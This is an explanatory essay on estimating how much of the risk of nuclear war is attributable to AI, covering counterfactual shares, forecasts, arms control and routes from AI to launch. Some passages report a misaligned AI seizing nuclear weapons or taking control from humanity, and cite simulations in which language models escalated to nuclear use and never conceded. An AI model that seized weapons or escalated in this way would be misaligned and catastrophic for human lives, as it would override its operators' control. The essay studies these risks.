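# Attributing a Share of Nuclear War Risk to AI

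## What it means to call AI a risk factor for nuclear war

Rivalry between powerful states, large arsenals, and human error all make nuclear war more likely. Researchers who study catastrophic risk have started to count artificial intelligence (AI) among these risk factors. Even if AI neither is the weapon nor fires it, it could speed up an arms race or mislead a commander in a crisis, leading people to launch warheads that already exist. Attribution means estimating how much of the probability of nuclear war is due to AI when all these causes act together.

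80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, published a profile of nuclear war as a problem to work on, putting the chance of such a war in the next 100 years at something like 20–50%. A commenter found it striking that the profile had so little about advancing AI, and tentatively guessed that over roughly the next three decades, risks linked to AI might "account for the majority" of the danger of nuclear war. The commenter admitted to having no great basis for a number.

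People can agree or disagree with that guess before they have settled what it means. "Account for" could mean that AI will play some part in most of the nuclear wars that might happen. This reading makes the guess close to trivial, since most military headquarters will probably have AI software within 30 years, and nearly any war would then involve some AI. Or it could mean that most of the nuclear wars that might happen would not happen without AI. This second claim is much stronger, and it is the one worth estimating because it bears on what people could change by developing AI differently.

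### Direct risks and risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord gave this second reading a precise form in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. His subject was existential catastrophe: human extinction, or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. (The boundary is a bit fuzzy. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, take over Ord's definition and count unrecoverable collapse and dystopia under it, while Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that writers still do not use the term uniformly.)

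In this vocabulary, a direct risk is an event that would itself be the catastrophe. A risk factor raises the probability of a catastrophe that happens through some other event. Ord's usual example of a risk factor is great-power war, meaning direct armed conflict between the world's most powerful states, with or without nuclear weapons. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he imagines pressing a button that rules out any such war for a century and asks how far total existential risk would drop. He guesses about a tenth. He thinks the same question, "What if you didn't have it?", works for anything.

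The book turns the question into a subtraction. A factor's contribution is the risk at the level people expect the factor to have, minus the risk at its minimum level. With $X$ for the catastrophe and $f$ for the level of the factor, that is

$$\text{contribution} = P(X \mid f_{\text{expected}}) - P(X \mid f_{\text{minimum}}),$$

where the upright bar means "given".

That bar is easy to misread. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* reproduces a passage of the book in which Ord asks how much risk would disappear "if you knew" that the great powers would not fight. In the interview, he instead imagines pressing a button. For AI, the difference between these two questions could be large. Unlike pressing a button that stops AI, learning that AI progress was going to stall for 30 years would also tell someone about the rest of the world. It might be bad news, since a depression or a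 major war could be the cause.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gives two reasons why existential risk from climate change looks lower than it did. People cut emissions below the path they were on, which lowered the risk. Scientists also narrowed the range for how strongly temperature responds to carbon, which only showed that the risk had been lower all along. Saying that some share of nuclear risk is *due to* AI is a claim of the first kind, because it means that AI changes the risk itself and not just our estimate of it.

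The other adjustment is to replace Ord's $X$, existential catastrophe, with nuclear war. Most imaginable nuclear wars would fall short of an existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours estimates a 20–50% chance of a nuclear war and an existential risk from nuclear war of around 0.01%, which implies one existential catastrophe for every 2,000 to 5,000 nuclear wars. Other estimates it cites go up to 1%, so the ratio could be off by a factor of a hundred. Ord likewise knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with existing arsenals to human extinction, though he expected the arsenals to grow.

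*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a formula that keeps the two events apart. It splits existential risk into the part that comes by way of a specified catastrophe and the part that does not. With nuclear war as the specified catastrophe, it reads

$$P(\text{existential}) = P(\text{war}) \times P(\text{existential} \mid \text{war}) + P(\text{existential, no war}).$$

AI can affect the terms on both sides of the plus sign. It is a risk factor if it makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, which raises $P(\text{war})$. If AI systems cause the catastrophe themselves, for example by permanently taking control away from humanity without a nuclear war, they add to the last term, and AI is a direct risk. Most of the literature on existential risk from AI has been about this direct risk, which Ord put at one in ten over the coming century.

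Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote about the other role, in which AI magnifies older sources of existential risk. They hypothesize that AI which already exists, or which developers have a clear path to building, can do this without anything like human-level general intelligence. One of their examples is the belief, common in the United States, that China must not win in AI. Whether or not it is sound, this belief can feed an arms race, make governments less willing to coordinate, and produce what they call an "AI cold war dynamic" in which physical conflict between the states becomes more likely, even if no AI system has goals of its own.

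Their position paper maps possible causal links but gives no probability for the one between AI and nuclear war. The two researchers also acknowledge that they leave AI's benefits almost entirely aside. The paper is therefore decent support for the idea that routes from AI to war exist, but it cannot show how much risk those routes add up to, or even that AI makes nuclear war more likely on balance.

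### From a contribution to a share

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose the probability of at least one nuclear war in the next 30 years is 20% in the projected world, which is the future people now expect, including how they expect AI to develop. Suppose it is 8% in the reference world, a specified alternative with no AI, or with less or safer AI.

A probability over a period is the chance that the event happens at least once during that period. If we picture 100 futures that look equally plausible today, the 20% means that a nuclear war breaks out in 20 of them within the 30 years. In the reference world, a war breaks out in 8 out of 100.

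The difference is 12 percentage points. A percentage point is the unit for subtracting one percentage from another, and it is worth being fussy about, because "AI raises the risk by 12%" would mean something else: 12% of 8% is about one point. (Going from 8% to 20% is a rise of 150%.) Dividing the 12 points by the total gives the counterfactual share, the fraction of the probability of nuclear war that would disappear in the reference world:

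$$\text{share} = \frac{P_{\text{projected}} - P_{\text{reference}}}{P_{\text{projected}}} = \frac{0.20 - 0.08}{0.20} = 0.60.$$

So in the illustration, 60% of the risk is due to AI. By this measure, when the commenter says "majority," the commenter is claiming that removing AI would more than halve the probability of nuclear war.

It helps to have both the share and the points, because the share alone doesn't show how much risk AI adds. If both invented probabilities were ten times smaller, the share would still be 60%, but AI would add 1.2 percentage points of risk instead of 12.

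Forecasters often give the chance of war per year, and converting it trips people up. 80,000 Hours collected eight estimates of the probability of a nuclear attack or war, each as an annual figure and as a probability by 2100. Superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in a 2022 tournament came out at 0.54% a year for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people. Over the 75 or so years to the end of the century, simple multiplication would make that about 41%. The table has 33%. Multiplication counts a future with two wars twice, when the question is only whether there is at least one. The correct method multiplies together the chances of getting through each year safely and subtracts the result from one:

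$$P(\text{at least one war in } n \text{ years}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

The same formula, run backwards, converts the illustrative 20% over 30 years to about 0.74% a year, and the 8% to about 0.28%. This assumes that the annual chance stays constant, which is hard to believe while AI is changing quickly. Both annual figures fall within the range of 0.25% to 2.5% that 80,000 Hours considers typical of the estimates it found, so the illustrative numbers are at least a plausible size.

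Each estimate in the table is for the world as the forecasters expected it to go. The table has no matching estimates for a world without AI, and calculating AI's share of the risk requires both. The missing estimates are probably a good part of why the commenter could only guess.

Counterfactual shares of nuclear war risk can add up to more than 100%, because the same war can depend on more than one factor. A 60% share for AI therefore doesn't limit everything else to 40%. The share of existing arsenals is still 100%, since there could be no nuclear war if no state had nuclear weapons. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord says that risk factors in general overlap, so they "don't have to add to one".

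AI's contribution can also be negative. *Existential risk factor*, a wiki entry on Ord's term, contrasts it with a security factor, which lowers the probability of catastrophe. AI might be a security factor for nuclear war, for instance if it helped officers recognise false alarms. If the two illustrative figures were swapped, so that the projected world had a risk of 8% and the reference world 20%, AI's contribution would be minus 12 percentage points. The formula would then give a share of minus 150%, which can't be read as a fraction of the risk, so it is clearer to say that AI lowers the risk by 12 points. A positive contribution is also a net effect, equal to the probability of war that AI adds minus the probability it removes.

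### Whether the distinction holds up

Some readers of Ord's work don't bother with the distinction between risks and risk factors, because so many hazards are both. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone, or it could cause a war that does. An AI system with goals its makers never intended might act on its own, or it might do its damage with pathogens or nuclear weapons, so that a "direct" AI catastrophe would look like a pandemic or a nuclear war.

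Ord concedes a good deal of this. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes another passage in which he writes that many risks of global catastrophe "also act as existential risk factors", since humanity may be more vulnerable afterwards. Nuclear war is the obvious example, and *A critique of The Precipice* constructs a dispute over whether to prioritize it or AI. One person wants to put AI first because its raw probability is highest. Another wants to put nuclear war first, partly because humanity could survive a nuclear exchange but be left vulnerable to a later catastrophe that would end it. The four critics could not see a non-arbitrary way to settle the dispute.

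In the discussion of the nuclear profile, one participant took the objection further. They thought that because AI is a general-purpose technology, essentially all of its risk would have to pass through some more concrete event, so they found it confusing to compare AI with the things it acts through. Describing a risk more broadly also makes it look bigger. Language models pose less risk than AI, AI less than computers, and computers less than subatomic particles, which by the formula above have a counterfactual share of 100% in every war.

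"Direct risk" and "risk factor" are two ways of counting the same catastrophes. The first assigns each possible catastrophe to the event that would constitute it, so each is counted once and the categories sum to the total risk. The second measures how much the total risk would change without a given cause, so the same catastrophe can count toward several causes. Both are expressed in percentage points of probability, so they can be compared, which Ord considers a main attraction of the approach. They shouldn't be added together, because the same catastrophe may be counted more than once.

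The distinction between a direct risk and a risk factor matters only when risks are compared or added, and it depends on which total is being estimated. Nuclear war is a direct risk in a total of nuclear wars, but largely a risk factor in a total of existential catastrophes. If an AI system launched nuclear missiles on its own initiative, the resulting war would belong in both a count of nuclear wars and a count of AI catastrophes. This is a problem only if someone adds the two counts, because the war would then be counted twice.

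This reply works less well against the example of subatomic particles, because a broader cause does get a larger share however the share is calculated. Ord had a related worry that people could use his concept of a risk factor to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, since almost everything, including better education, affects existential risk somehow.

An estimate of AI's share of nuclear war risk is more useful if it specifies the alternative world it assumes. It helps to choose one that somebody could describe and perhaps bring about, such as a world in which states keep AI out of nuclear command or in which AI progress is ten years slower. A world without computers or subatomic particles is of little use for this purpose. Two people who both attribute 60% of the risk to AI may have compared our world with quite different alternatives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes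 a similar recommendation for risk assessments in general, which is to compare the causal pathways behind them before comparing their final probabilities.

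## Choosing the war, the period and the world without AI

A claim that AI accounts for 60% of the risk of nuclear war has no definite meaning until the person making it specifies the war, the period, and what they assume would exist in place of AI.

### Which war

People use "nuclear war" to mean, in increasing order of severity, the detonation of a single weapon in a conflict, an exchange of 100 or more warheads, a war that kills a tenth of humanity, or an existential catastrophe.

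Estimates of nuclear risk depend heavily on the definition used. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put several definitions to the same pool of forecasters. The superforecasters' 33% for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2100 comes from that tournament. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists their probability for a loss of at least 10% of humanity as 4%, about an eighth as high. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* gives their median for nuclear weapons cutting the world's population below 5,000 by 2100 as 0.07%, lower again by a factor of nearly sixty.

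Williams and colleagues also ran a larger survey, asking 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The table below presents these and a few other estimates in comparable form. The figures in the last column are converted from the forecasters' estimates by assuming a constant annual chance, and the forecasters did not give them directly.

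| Event | Who estimated it | Published figure | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detonation as an act of war | Metaculus forecasters, 2024 | 0.92% a year | 24% |
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.54% a year | 15% |
| Nuclear war kills at least 1 million | Conference survey, 2008 | 0.39% a year | 11% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | Experts, 2024 | 5% by 2045 | 7% |
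| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | Superforecasters, 2024 | 1% by 2045 | 1.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10% of humanity | Experts, 2022 | 8% by 2100 | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10% of humanity | Superforecasters, 2022 | 4% by 2100 | 1.5% |
| Population falls below 5,000 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.07% by 2100 | 0.03% |

Less evidence is available for an exchange of 100 or more warheads. A figure that circulates in online discussions is a chance of about 0.1% a year of at least 100 detonations in the United States, Russia or China, which comes to about 3% over 30 years. It excludes a war between India and Pakistan, however large.

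Differences in definition don't explain all of the spread. Any war that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, also kills 10 million, so the 10-million event should be a good deal more likely. Yet the superforecasters of 2024 gave it about the same probability that the superforecasters of 2022 gave to the loss of a tenth of humanity. At least one group must be off, or the two groups saw the world differently. The experts also disagreed among themselves, and the middle half of their answers to the 10-million question ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Anyone who takes the risk with AI from one survey and the risk without AI from another could easily measure the difference between two panels of forecasters rather than the effect of AI.

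The definition can also change AI's share, even if nobody changes their mind about what AI does. Suppose AI made accidental detonations more common, say through faulty control software, and had no other effect. In Williams and colleagues' survey, the median expert would quadruple their forecast of a 10-million-death catastrophe on learning that a deliberate detonation was going to happen by 2030, but would not change it on learning of an accidental one. So this AI would have a sizeable share of the risk that "a state's nuclear weapon goes off and kills someone" (one of the definitions in the 80,000 Hours table) but, on the median expert's view, close to no share of the risk of the larger catastrophe. It would also have no share of the risk of "detonation as an act of war", because accidents aren't acts of war.

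The running illustration, with its invented figures of 20% and 8%, uses the broadest definition of war: at least one nuclear weapon detonated as an act of war, anywhere in the world. Its 20% is a little below the 24% in the first row. The same 20% would be very alarming for a war that kills a tenth of humanity.

### Which years

A period has a starting date as well as a length. A 2022 forecast of war "by 2100" includes years that have since passed without a nuclear war, and the forecasters made it before much of what has happened in AI and in arms control. The illustration runs for 30 years from 2026. (The length matters for the share as well as for the total, since AI's influence may be larger in the 2040s than it is now.)

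There are few recent estimates, and none replaces the older surveys as a baseline. *Composite model* (2026), a self-published web page, reports that Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear detonation by 2050 at 35% in June 2026. That is about 1.8% a year, twice the 2024 figure in the table. It would be important if it were right, but it is second-hand, and the page gives the same 35% for a third world war by 2050, which might be a coincidence or a copying error. Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a Harvard seminar announcement, gives estimates of 5% from experts and 1% from superforecasters by 2045. These match the medians from the 2024 survey, and the announcement describes the same kind of two-part survey, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) held three workshops in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chances of nuclear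 escalation, largely to find out how far they disagreed and why.

The older surveys, however, predate the end of New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons (long-range weapons meant for the other side's cities, bases and industry). It expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). The two countries also told each other whenever they moved a nuclear weapon, more than 25,000 times over the treaty's life according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), and for much of that time they inspected each other's bases.

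The danger exists without AI. Without limits or notifications, each side finds it harder to read the other's intentions and may keep adding weapons because it assumes the worst. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* cites experts who think each country could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. The experts in NPR's report did not expect an immediate arms race, though they thought that could change.

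Nothing has replaced the treaty since then. In February the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), by the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no concrete agreement on arms control (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). China wants the other two to make deep cuts first. It has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

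The median participant in Williams and colleagues' survey would not have changed their forecast on hearing of a summit between adversaries. A secure crisis communications network among all nuclear-armed states would have changed it, and the median expert thought such a network would cut the risk by a quarter. Xi proposed something similar in Shenzhen, but for only three states.

In Metaculus' *Conditional on New START being renewed or replaced by another similar treaty*, 15 forecasters put the chance of a Russian–American nuclear exchange by 2035 at 3.6%, supposing that a treaty was in force. So far, New START has been neither renewed nor replaced. Even a matching forecast for the world without a treaty would not give the treaty's effect. Someone who hears of a new agreement might lower their forecast only because the agreement is a sign that the two countries are getting on better. Williams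 and colleagues make this point about their own conditional questions, using arms control as their example.

The treaty would presumably have lapsed without AI too. The stated reasons were Trump's view that it was a bad deal and his wish to bring in China. Before it expired, Ord had already concluded that nuclear risk had risen, for reasons unrelated to AI: the invasion of Ukraine, the coming end of the treaty, and a collapse in funding for work on nuclear peace after a foundation that had supplied about 45% of it pulled out. Developments like these belong in both the projected world and the reference world. If they added four percentage points to both of the invented figures, the risk would be 24% with AI and 12% without it. AI would still add 12 points, but its share would drop from 60% to 50%.

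That sum is right only if the lapse adds the same amount of risk in both worlds, and it might not. Reuters quotes Karim Haggag, the director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who expects relations between nuclear states to be more prone to crisis without transparency, "especially with artificial intelligence" and other new technologies. If he is right, the lapse adds more points in the world with AI, and the share might not fall. The lapse could also be counted twice. Forecasters in 2024 knew when the treaty would run out, and some of the more worried ones cited weakening arms control among their reasons, so their estimates probably already include part of its effect.

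### Which alternative to AI

A reference world is easiest to choose by asking what someone wants to learn from the comparison. Take three candidates. One has no advanced AI at all. Another has AI held at its 2026 level, so that existing systems spread into offices and headquarters but nobody builds more capable ones. In the third, AI advances about as fast as people expect, but the major powers cooperate on it, for instance by agreeing to keep it away from launch decisions. With the invented 20% for the projected world each time, and equally invented figures for the alternatives, the shares come out like this:

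| Reference world | Risk over 30 years | Points due to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 8% | 12 | 60% |
| AI held at its 2026 level | 10% | 10 | 50% |
| AI developed under cooperation | 14% | 6 | 30% |

The projected world is the same in every row. People who quoted 60% and 30% could agree on all four probabilities and disagree only about which question was worth asking. The rows also divide the 12 points by source. The spread of existing AI accounts for two (the step from 8% to 10%), further progress would add four even with cooperation, and the lack of cooperation adds the last six. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement on AI would care mostly about those six.

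Epidemiologists have dealt with the same choice for decades. They speak of the fraction of a disease attributable to an exposure such as smoking, and they define it as the proportional fall in disease that would follow if exposure dropped to some alternative level, other things being equal. Popova, Patra and Rehm (2009), in *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, write it as

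$$\text{fraction} = \frac{\int RR(x)\,P(x)\,dx - \int RR(x)\,P'(x)\,dx}{\int RR(x)\,P(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $x$ is the level of exposure, $RR(x)$ is how many times as likely the disease is at that level as without exposure, $P(x)$ describes how much people actually smoke, and $P'(x)$ describes how much they would smoke in the reference world. AI's share is calculated the same way, by subtracting the reference world's total from the actual total and dividing by the actual total.

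For tobacco, researchers often set $P'$ to no smoking at all. On this basis, Popova and colleagues attributed 1.4 million days in Canadian acute care hospitals in 2002 to tobacco, or 6.6% of all such days. They then estimated that a 10% price rise, counselling, nicotine replacement and advice from doctors would together save about 33,000 days, roughly 2% of the first figure. Both figures are useful, but only the second estimates how many days those measures could save.

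Zero exposure is a clear reference level for smoking, because researchers can observe the many people who have never smoked. A living person can't have zero blood pressure, so the reference there has to be some healthy level. AI seems closer to blood pressure, because nobody can observe a great power that has no AI but is otherwise the same, and "no AI" doesn't specify which software already in use would have to be removed.

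Popova and colleagues also point out that if everyone stopped smoking, disease would persist for years because of past smoking. The effects of AI could persist too. If states had built extra missiles because they feared a rival's AI, those missiles would still be there after AI progress stopped. A reference world that begins in 2026 therefore includes the effects AI has already had, unlike one in which AI never existed.

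Williams and colleagues come closest to publishing a share that matches one of these reference worlds. They asked experts and superforecasters how a policy of AI risk assessment would change the risk of a 10-million-death catastrophe. The median expert multiplied the risk by 0.8 and the median superforecaster by 0.93, or shares of 20% and 7%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from a 4% cut to a 40% cut. The reference world is the expected future plus one policy, so these numbers don't put an upper limit on the total risk AI might add.

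### What stays the same when AI goes

"Other things being equal" is harder to apply to AI than to cigarettes. Without AI, the United States and China would still disagree about Taiwan, but they would not be competing over AI chips. A sensible rule is to keep whatever would exist without AI and remove whatever AI causes. Holding the tension between the two countries fixed at its expected value would make the share too small, because raising that tension is one of the main ways AI could add to the risk.

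The opposite mistake is to remove AI and assume that nothing takes its place. 80,000 Hours lists other technologies that could weaken deterrence by 2100. Deterrence relies on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Better remote sensing and more accurate weapons could let an attacker destroy the other side's nuclear forces in a first strike, possibly with conventional weapons. Missile defences could lead a state to hope it would survive retaliation. Hypersonic and cruise missiles leave less time to decide how to respond once they are detected, and their payloads and targets are harder to identify. Cyber attacks on nuclear systems are also plausible.

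AI could contribute to several of these, but some would happen without it, perhaps later. If a state would have found its rival's missile launchers without AI, using ordinary satellites and more analysts, then a war caused by the launchers' vulnerability isn't due to AI on the counterfactual measure. The 8% in the illustration therefore has to be the risk with these substitutes in place. Leaving them out would lower the reference risk and increase AI's share.

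How much the substitutes matter is uncertain, because experts disagree about whether these technologies are dangerous at all. Williams and colleagues asked participants how their forecasts would change if ballistic missile submarines became easier to detect, which should in theory threaten the most secure part of an arsenal. The median participant left their forecast unchanged. Many others would have changed theirs, but they did not agree on whether to raise or lower it.

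### Wars that AI causes and wars that AI prevents

Subtracting one total from another gives a net effect, and a net effect can hide a lot. Picture 100 futures again, and imagine running each one twice, once with AI and once in the reference world. There is a nuclear war in 20 of the runs with AI and in 8 of the runs without it. Let $c$ be the number of futures in which war happens only because of AI, and $p$ the number in which AI prevents a war. Then

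$$c - p = 20 - 8 = 12.$$

AI cannot prevent more wars than would have happened without it, so $p$ lies between 0 and 8, and $c$ between 12 and 20. The net share is 60% throughout these ranges, but the gross effect, which is the fraction of actual wars that would not have happened without AI, could be anything from 60% to 100%. The two probabilities are not enough to narrow that range. Only knowledge of how the individual wars come about could do so.

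AI could cause every nuclear war that occurs even if its net share is zero. If there were 8 wars in the runs with AI and 8 in the runs without it, AI might have no influence. Or it might prevent all 8 wars that occur without it, say by giving officers more reliable warning and more time, and cause 8 different ones. AI could also cause some wars when its net share is negative.

Someone who wants to know whether slower AI progress would make nuclear war less likely needs the net figure. The gross effects of each military use of AI are more informative for deciding which uses to prohibit, because a helpful warning system can offset a harmful targeting system in the total without making the targeting system any safer.

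### Signs of a badly specified claim

When a claim leaves the nuclear event unspecified, people tend to confuse wars of different sizes. They multiply the probability of any nuclear detonation by AI's supposed share, then treat the result as the probability of extinction. A missing period is easier to overlook because "AI accounts for half of nuclear risk" sounds complete, but it could refer to this year, when AI has had little time to change anything, or to the rest of the century.

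The reference world is probably the part people leave out most often. One test is to ask the person making the claim whether their number would change if AI stopped at today's level instead of never having existed. If they haven't thought about it, they haven't yet chosen a reference world. The commenter who guessed that AI-linked risks might make up most of the danger over the next three decades or so specified a period and, loosely, an event, but no reference world. A fuller version might be that, over the 30 years from 2026, more than half the probability of at least one nuclear detonation in war would disappear if AI stayed at its 2026 level.

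## Sorting the routes from AI to nuclear war

An AI system might start a nuclear war by launching a missile without orders. Or competition over AI might sour relations between two governments for twenty years, until a quarrel about something else turns into a nuclear war. If neither war would have happened without AI, both count equally toward the 12-point gap between the invented figures of 8% and 20%. But a ban on AI in launch systems would prevent only the first, and the evidence for the two routes is very different in kind. So it helps to identify what AI does on each route before estimating how much risk the routes add.

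### Three questions about a route

Suppose software that scans satellite data falsely reports incoming missiles. The duty officer believes the report and passes it up, an adviser recommends responding before the missiles land, and the head of state orders a launch.

The routes can be sorted by whether an AI system takes the decisive action, which is the last step that a person or machine could have withheld before launch. Here that step is the head of state's order, so a person takes the decisive action.

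A false alarm could start a nuclear war without AI, since early-warning systems raised false alarms long before anyone thought of putting modern AI in them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a report of an American attack that turned out to be false, and he chose not to pass it on as real. AI might make such a war more likely by raising more false alarms or making people quicker to believe them, and the extra wars would then be due to AI. If a route exists only because of AI, every war by that route is due to AI.

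One way to sort the routes is by how many human decisions lie between AI's contribution and the launch. The example has three. A decision counts only if the person had enough time and information to decide otherwise. An officer with thirty seconds and one screen can do little more than pass on what the screen shows, and so provides little protection.

AI has a direct role if an AI system takes the decisive action. If a person takes it, AI's role is contributing when AI, or the fear of it, is part of the crisis itself, usually with only a few decisions left before the launch. Its role is background when AI only changed the conditions in which a later crisis broke out, with years of decisions by several governments in between. The false alarm is a contributing case. The boundary between contributing and background is fuzzy, and careful people could disagree about where to put some routes. (A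 direct role is also not the same as a direct risk, which is about the event and not about who or what starts it.)

### When a machine launches

If an AI system seized nuclear weapons, or fired weapons it controlled against its operators' wishes, no human decision would follow its action. This route is the easiest to classify because it would not exist without AI, but it also has the thinnest evidence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list takeover by a misaligned AI system among five catastrophic risks. They argue that a system whose goals conflict with human values might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Their argument isn't specific to nuclear weapons, and a power-seeking system might well avoid a nuclear war, since it would need electricity and working data centres afterwards. The claim that such a system would start a nuclear war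 therefore needs a separate argument.

A government could also deliberately give a machine the authority to launch. People would then make the decision in advance, perhaps years before, and no one would have to decide at the moment of launch. AI's role would still be direct, but such a war would be possible without AI, since a state could build a simpler automatic trigger.

Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, thinks no government is likely to give AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, now or later. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that opponents could manipulate the data such a system relies on, and that there are no nuclear wars to train it on. American law also calls for a human in the loop, and in late 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. But his main argument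 is political. He thinks leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives, especially autocrats.

He adds that armed forces have little use for AI here. They want it to find targets that move and hide, whereas nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found no projects on nuclear decisions. This is probably his best evidence, although a secret project might never appear in a published request.

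Leaders have, however, let other people make the launch decision. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), a set of research notes by Oliver Guest, says that Eisenhower reportedly let regional commanders launch because he could not count on staying in contact with them. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system, as Guest understands it, let soldiers in a bunker decide whether to retaliate if an attack cut off the leadership. He considers it a safety measure because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. In both cases the leaders feared that they would be unable to give the order themselves, and a government with the same fear might be more willing to let a machine decide.

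States also have a strategic incentive to delegate nuclear decisions to automated systems, because a threat can be more believable if nobody can call it off. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems have this advantage. Guest replies that a state could get the same benefit by bluffing, since other countries would struggle to check whether it had really delegated anything.

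Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep humans in control, according to a 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The paper also mentions Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, though a drone that steers itself does not necessarily decide when to attack. Delegation looks unlikely on this evidence, but Singer's reasons apply mostly to leaders who feel secure enough to keep the decision for themselves. His argument also doesn't cover an AI system that acts without having been given authority.

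### The King's College London games

The most widely reported evidence about what AI would do with such authority comes from a paper by Payne, of King's College London. Payne had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

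On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and picked a move that did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The moves formed a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of them, without the ranking. To imitate accidents, each nuclear-level move had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side that made the move learned of the change.

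In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme moves to it. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, including threats. Payne told Axios that the models are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

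The 95% figure is now reported in different ways. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats of nuclear strikes. Singer writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% "of the time", which sounds like a share of decisions. The figure is the share of games in which either side made at least one nuclear strike, and games lasted about 16 turns on average.

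The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that made the more extreme move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides picked all-out war on the same turn. Under those rules, conceding would mostly be a way to lose, so it is less puzzling that no model did it. Payne suggests that training might teach a model to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. We can't tell from these games whether either explanation is right or whether the scoring caused the behavior.

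The games also cannot show that models are more warlike than people, because no people played. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics, though he cites an earlier experiment on a US–China crisis in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* finds that the results reveal little about real escalation, and prefers concrete scenarios informed by exercises with human players.

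The games suggest that giving one of these models launch authority would be a terrible idea, but not that anyone will. Payne writes that no one proposes it. The games are more relevant to models that advise human leaders, where the worrying result is how much a model's behaviour changed with the setting. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios, but officials who tested the model only in crises without deadlines could have concluded that it was cautious. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI had already reported that language models escalated in hard-to-predict ways in simulated military decisions.

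### Bad information and less time

The SIPRI paper distinguishes systems that describe a situation, systems that predict what will happen next and systems that recommend an action. It notes that even a description can lead a commander toward an escalatory conclusion through what it omits or how it is worded. Users also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. Software may be very good at calculating where a missile will land, but its predictions are weakest on the questions that matter most for deterrence, such as whether the other government is bluffing.

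On this route AI plays a contributing role. A person still gives the order, the war would have been possible without AI, and perhaps two or three decisions separate the faulty output from the launch. The number of decisions depends on the country. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes of a warning, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives people more time to discover a mistake. Sources don't always agree on who decides. The SIPRI researchers think China may require approval from a collective body, whereas Singer says the authority rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone.

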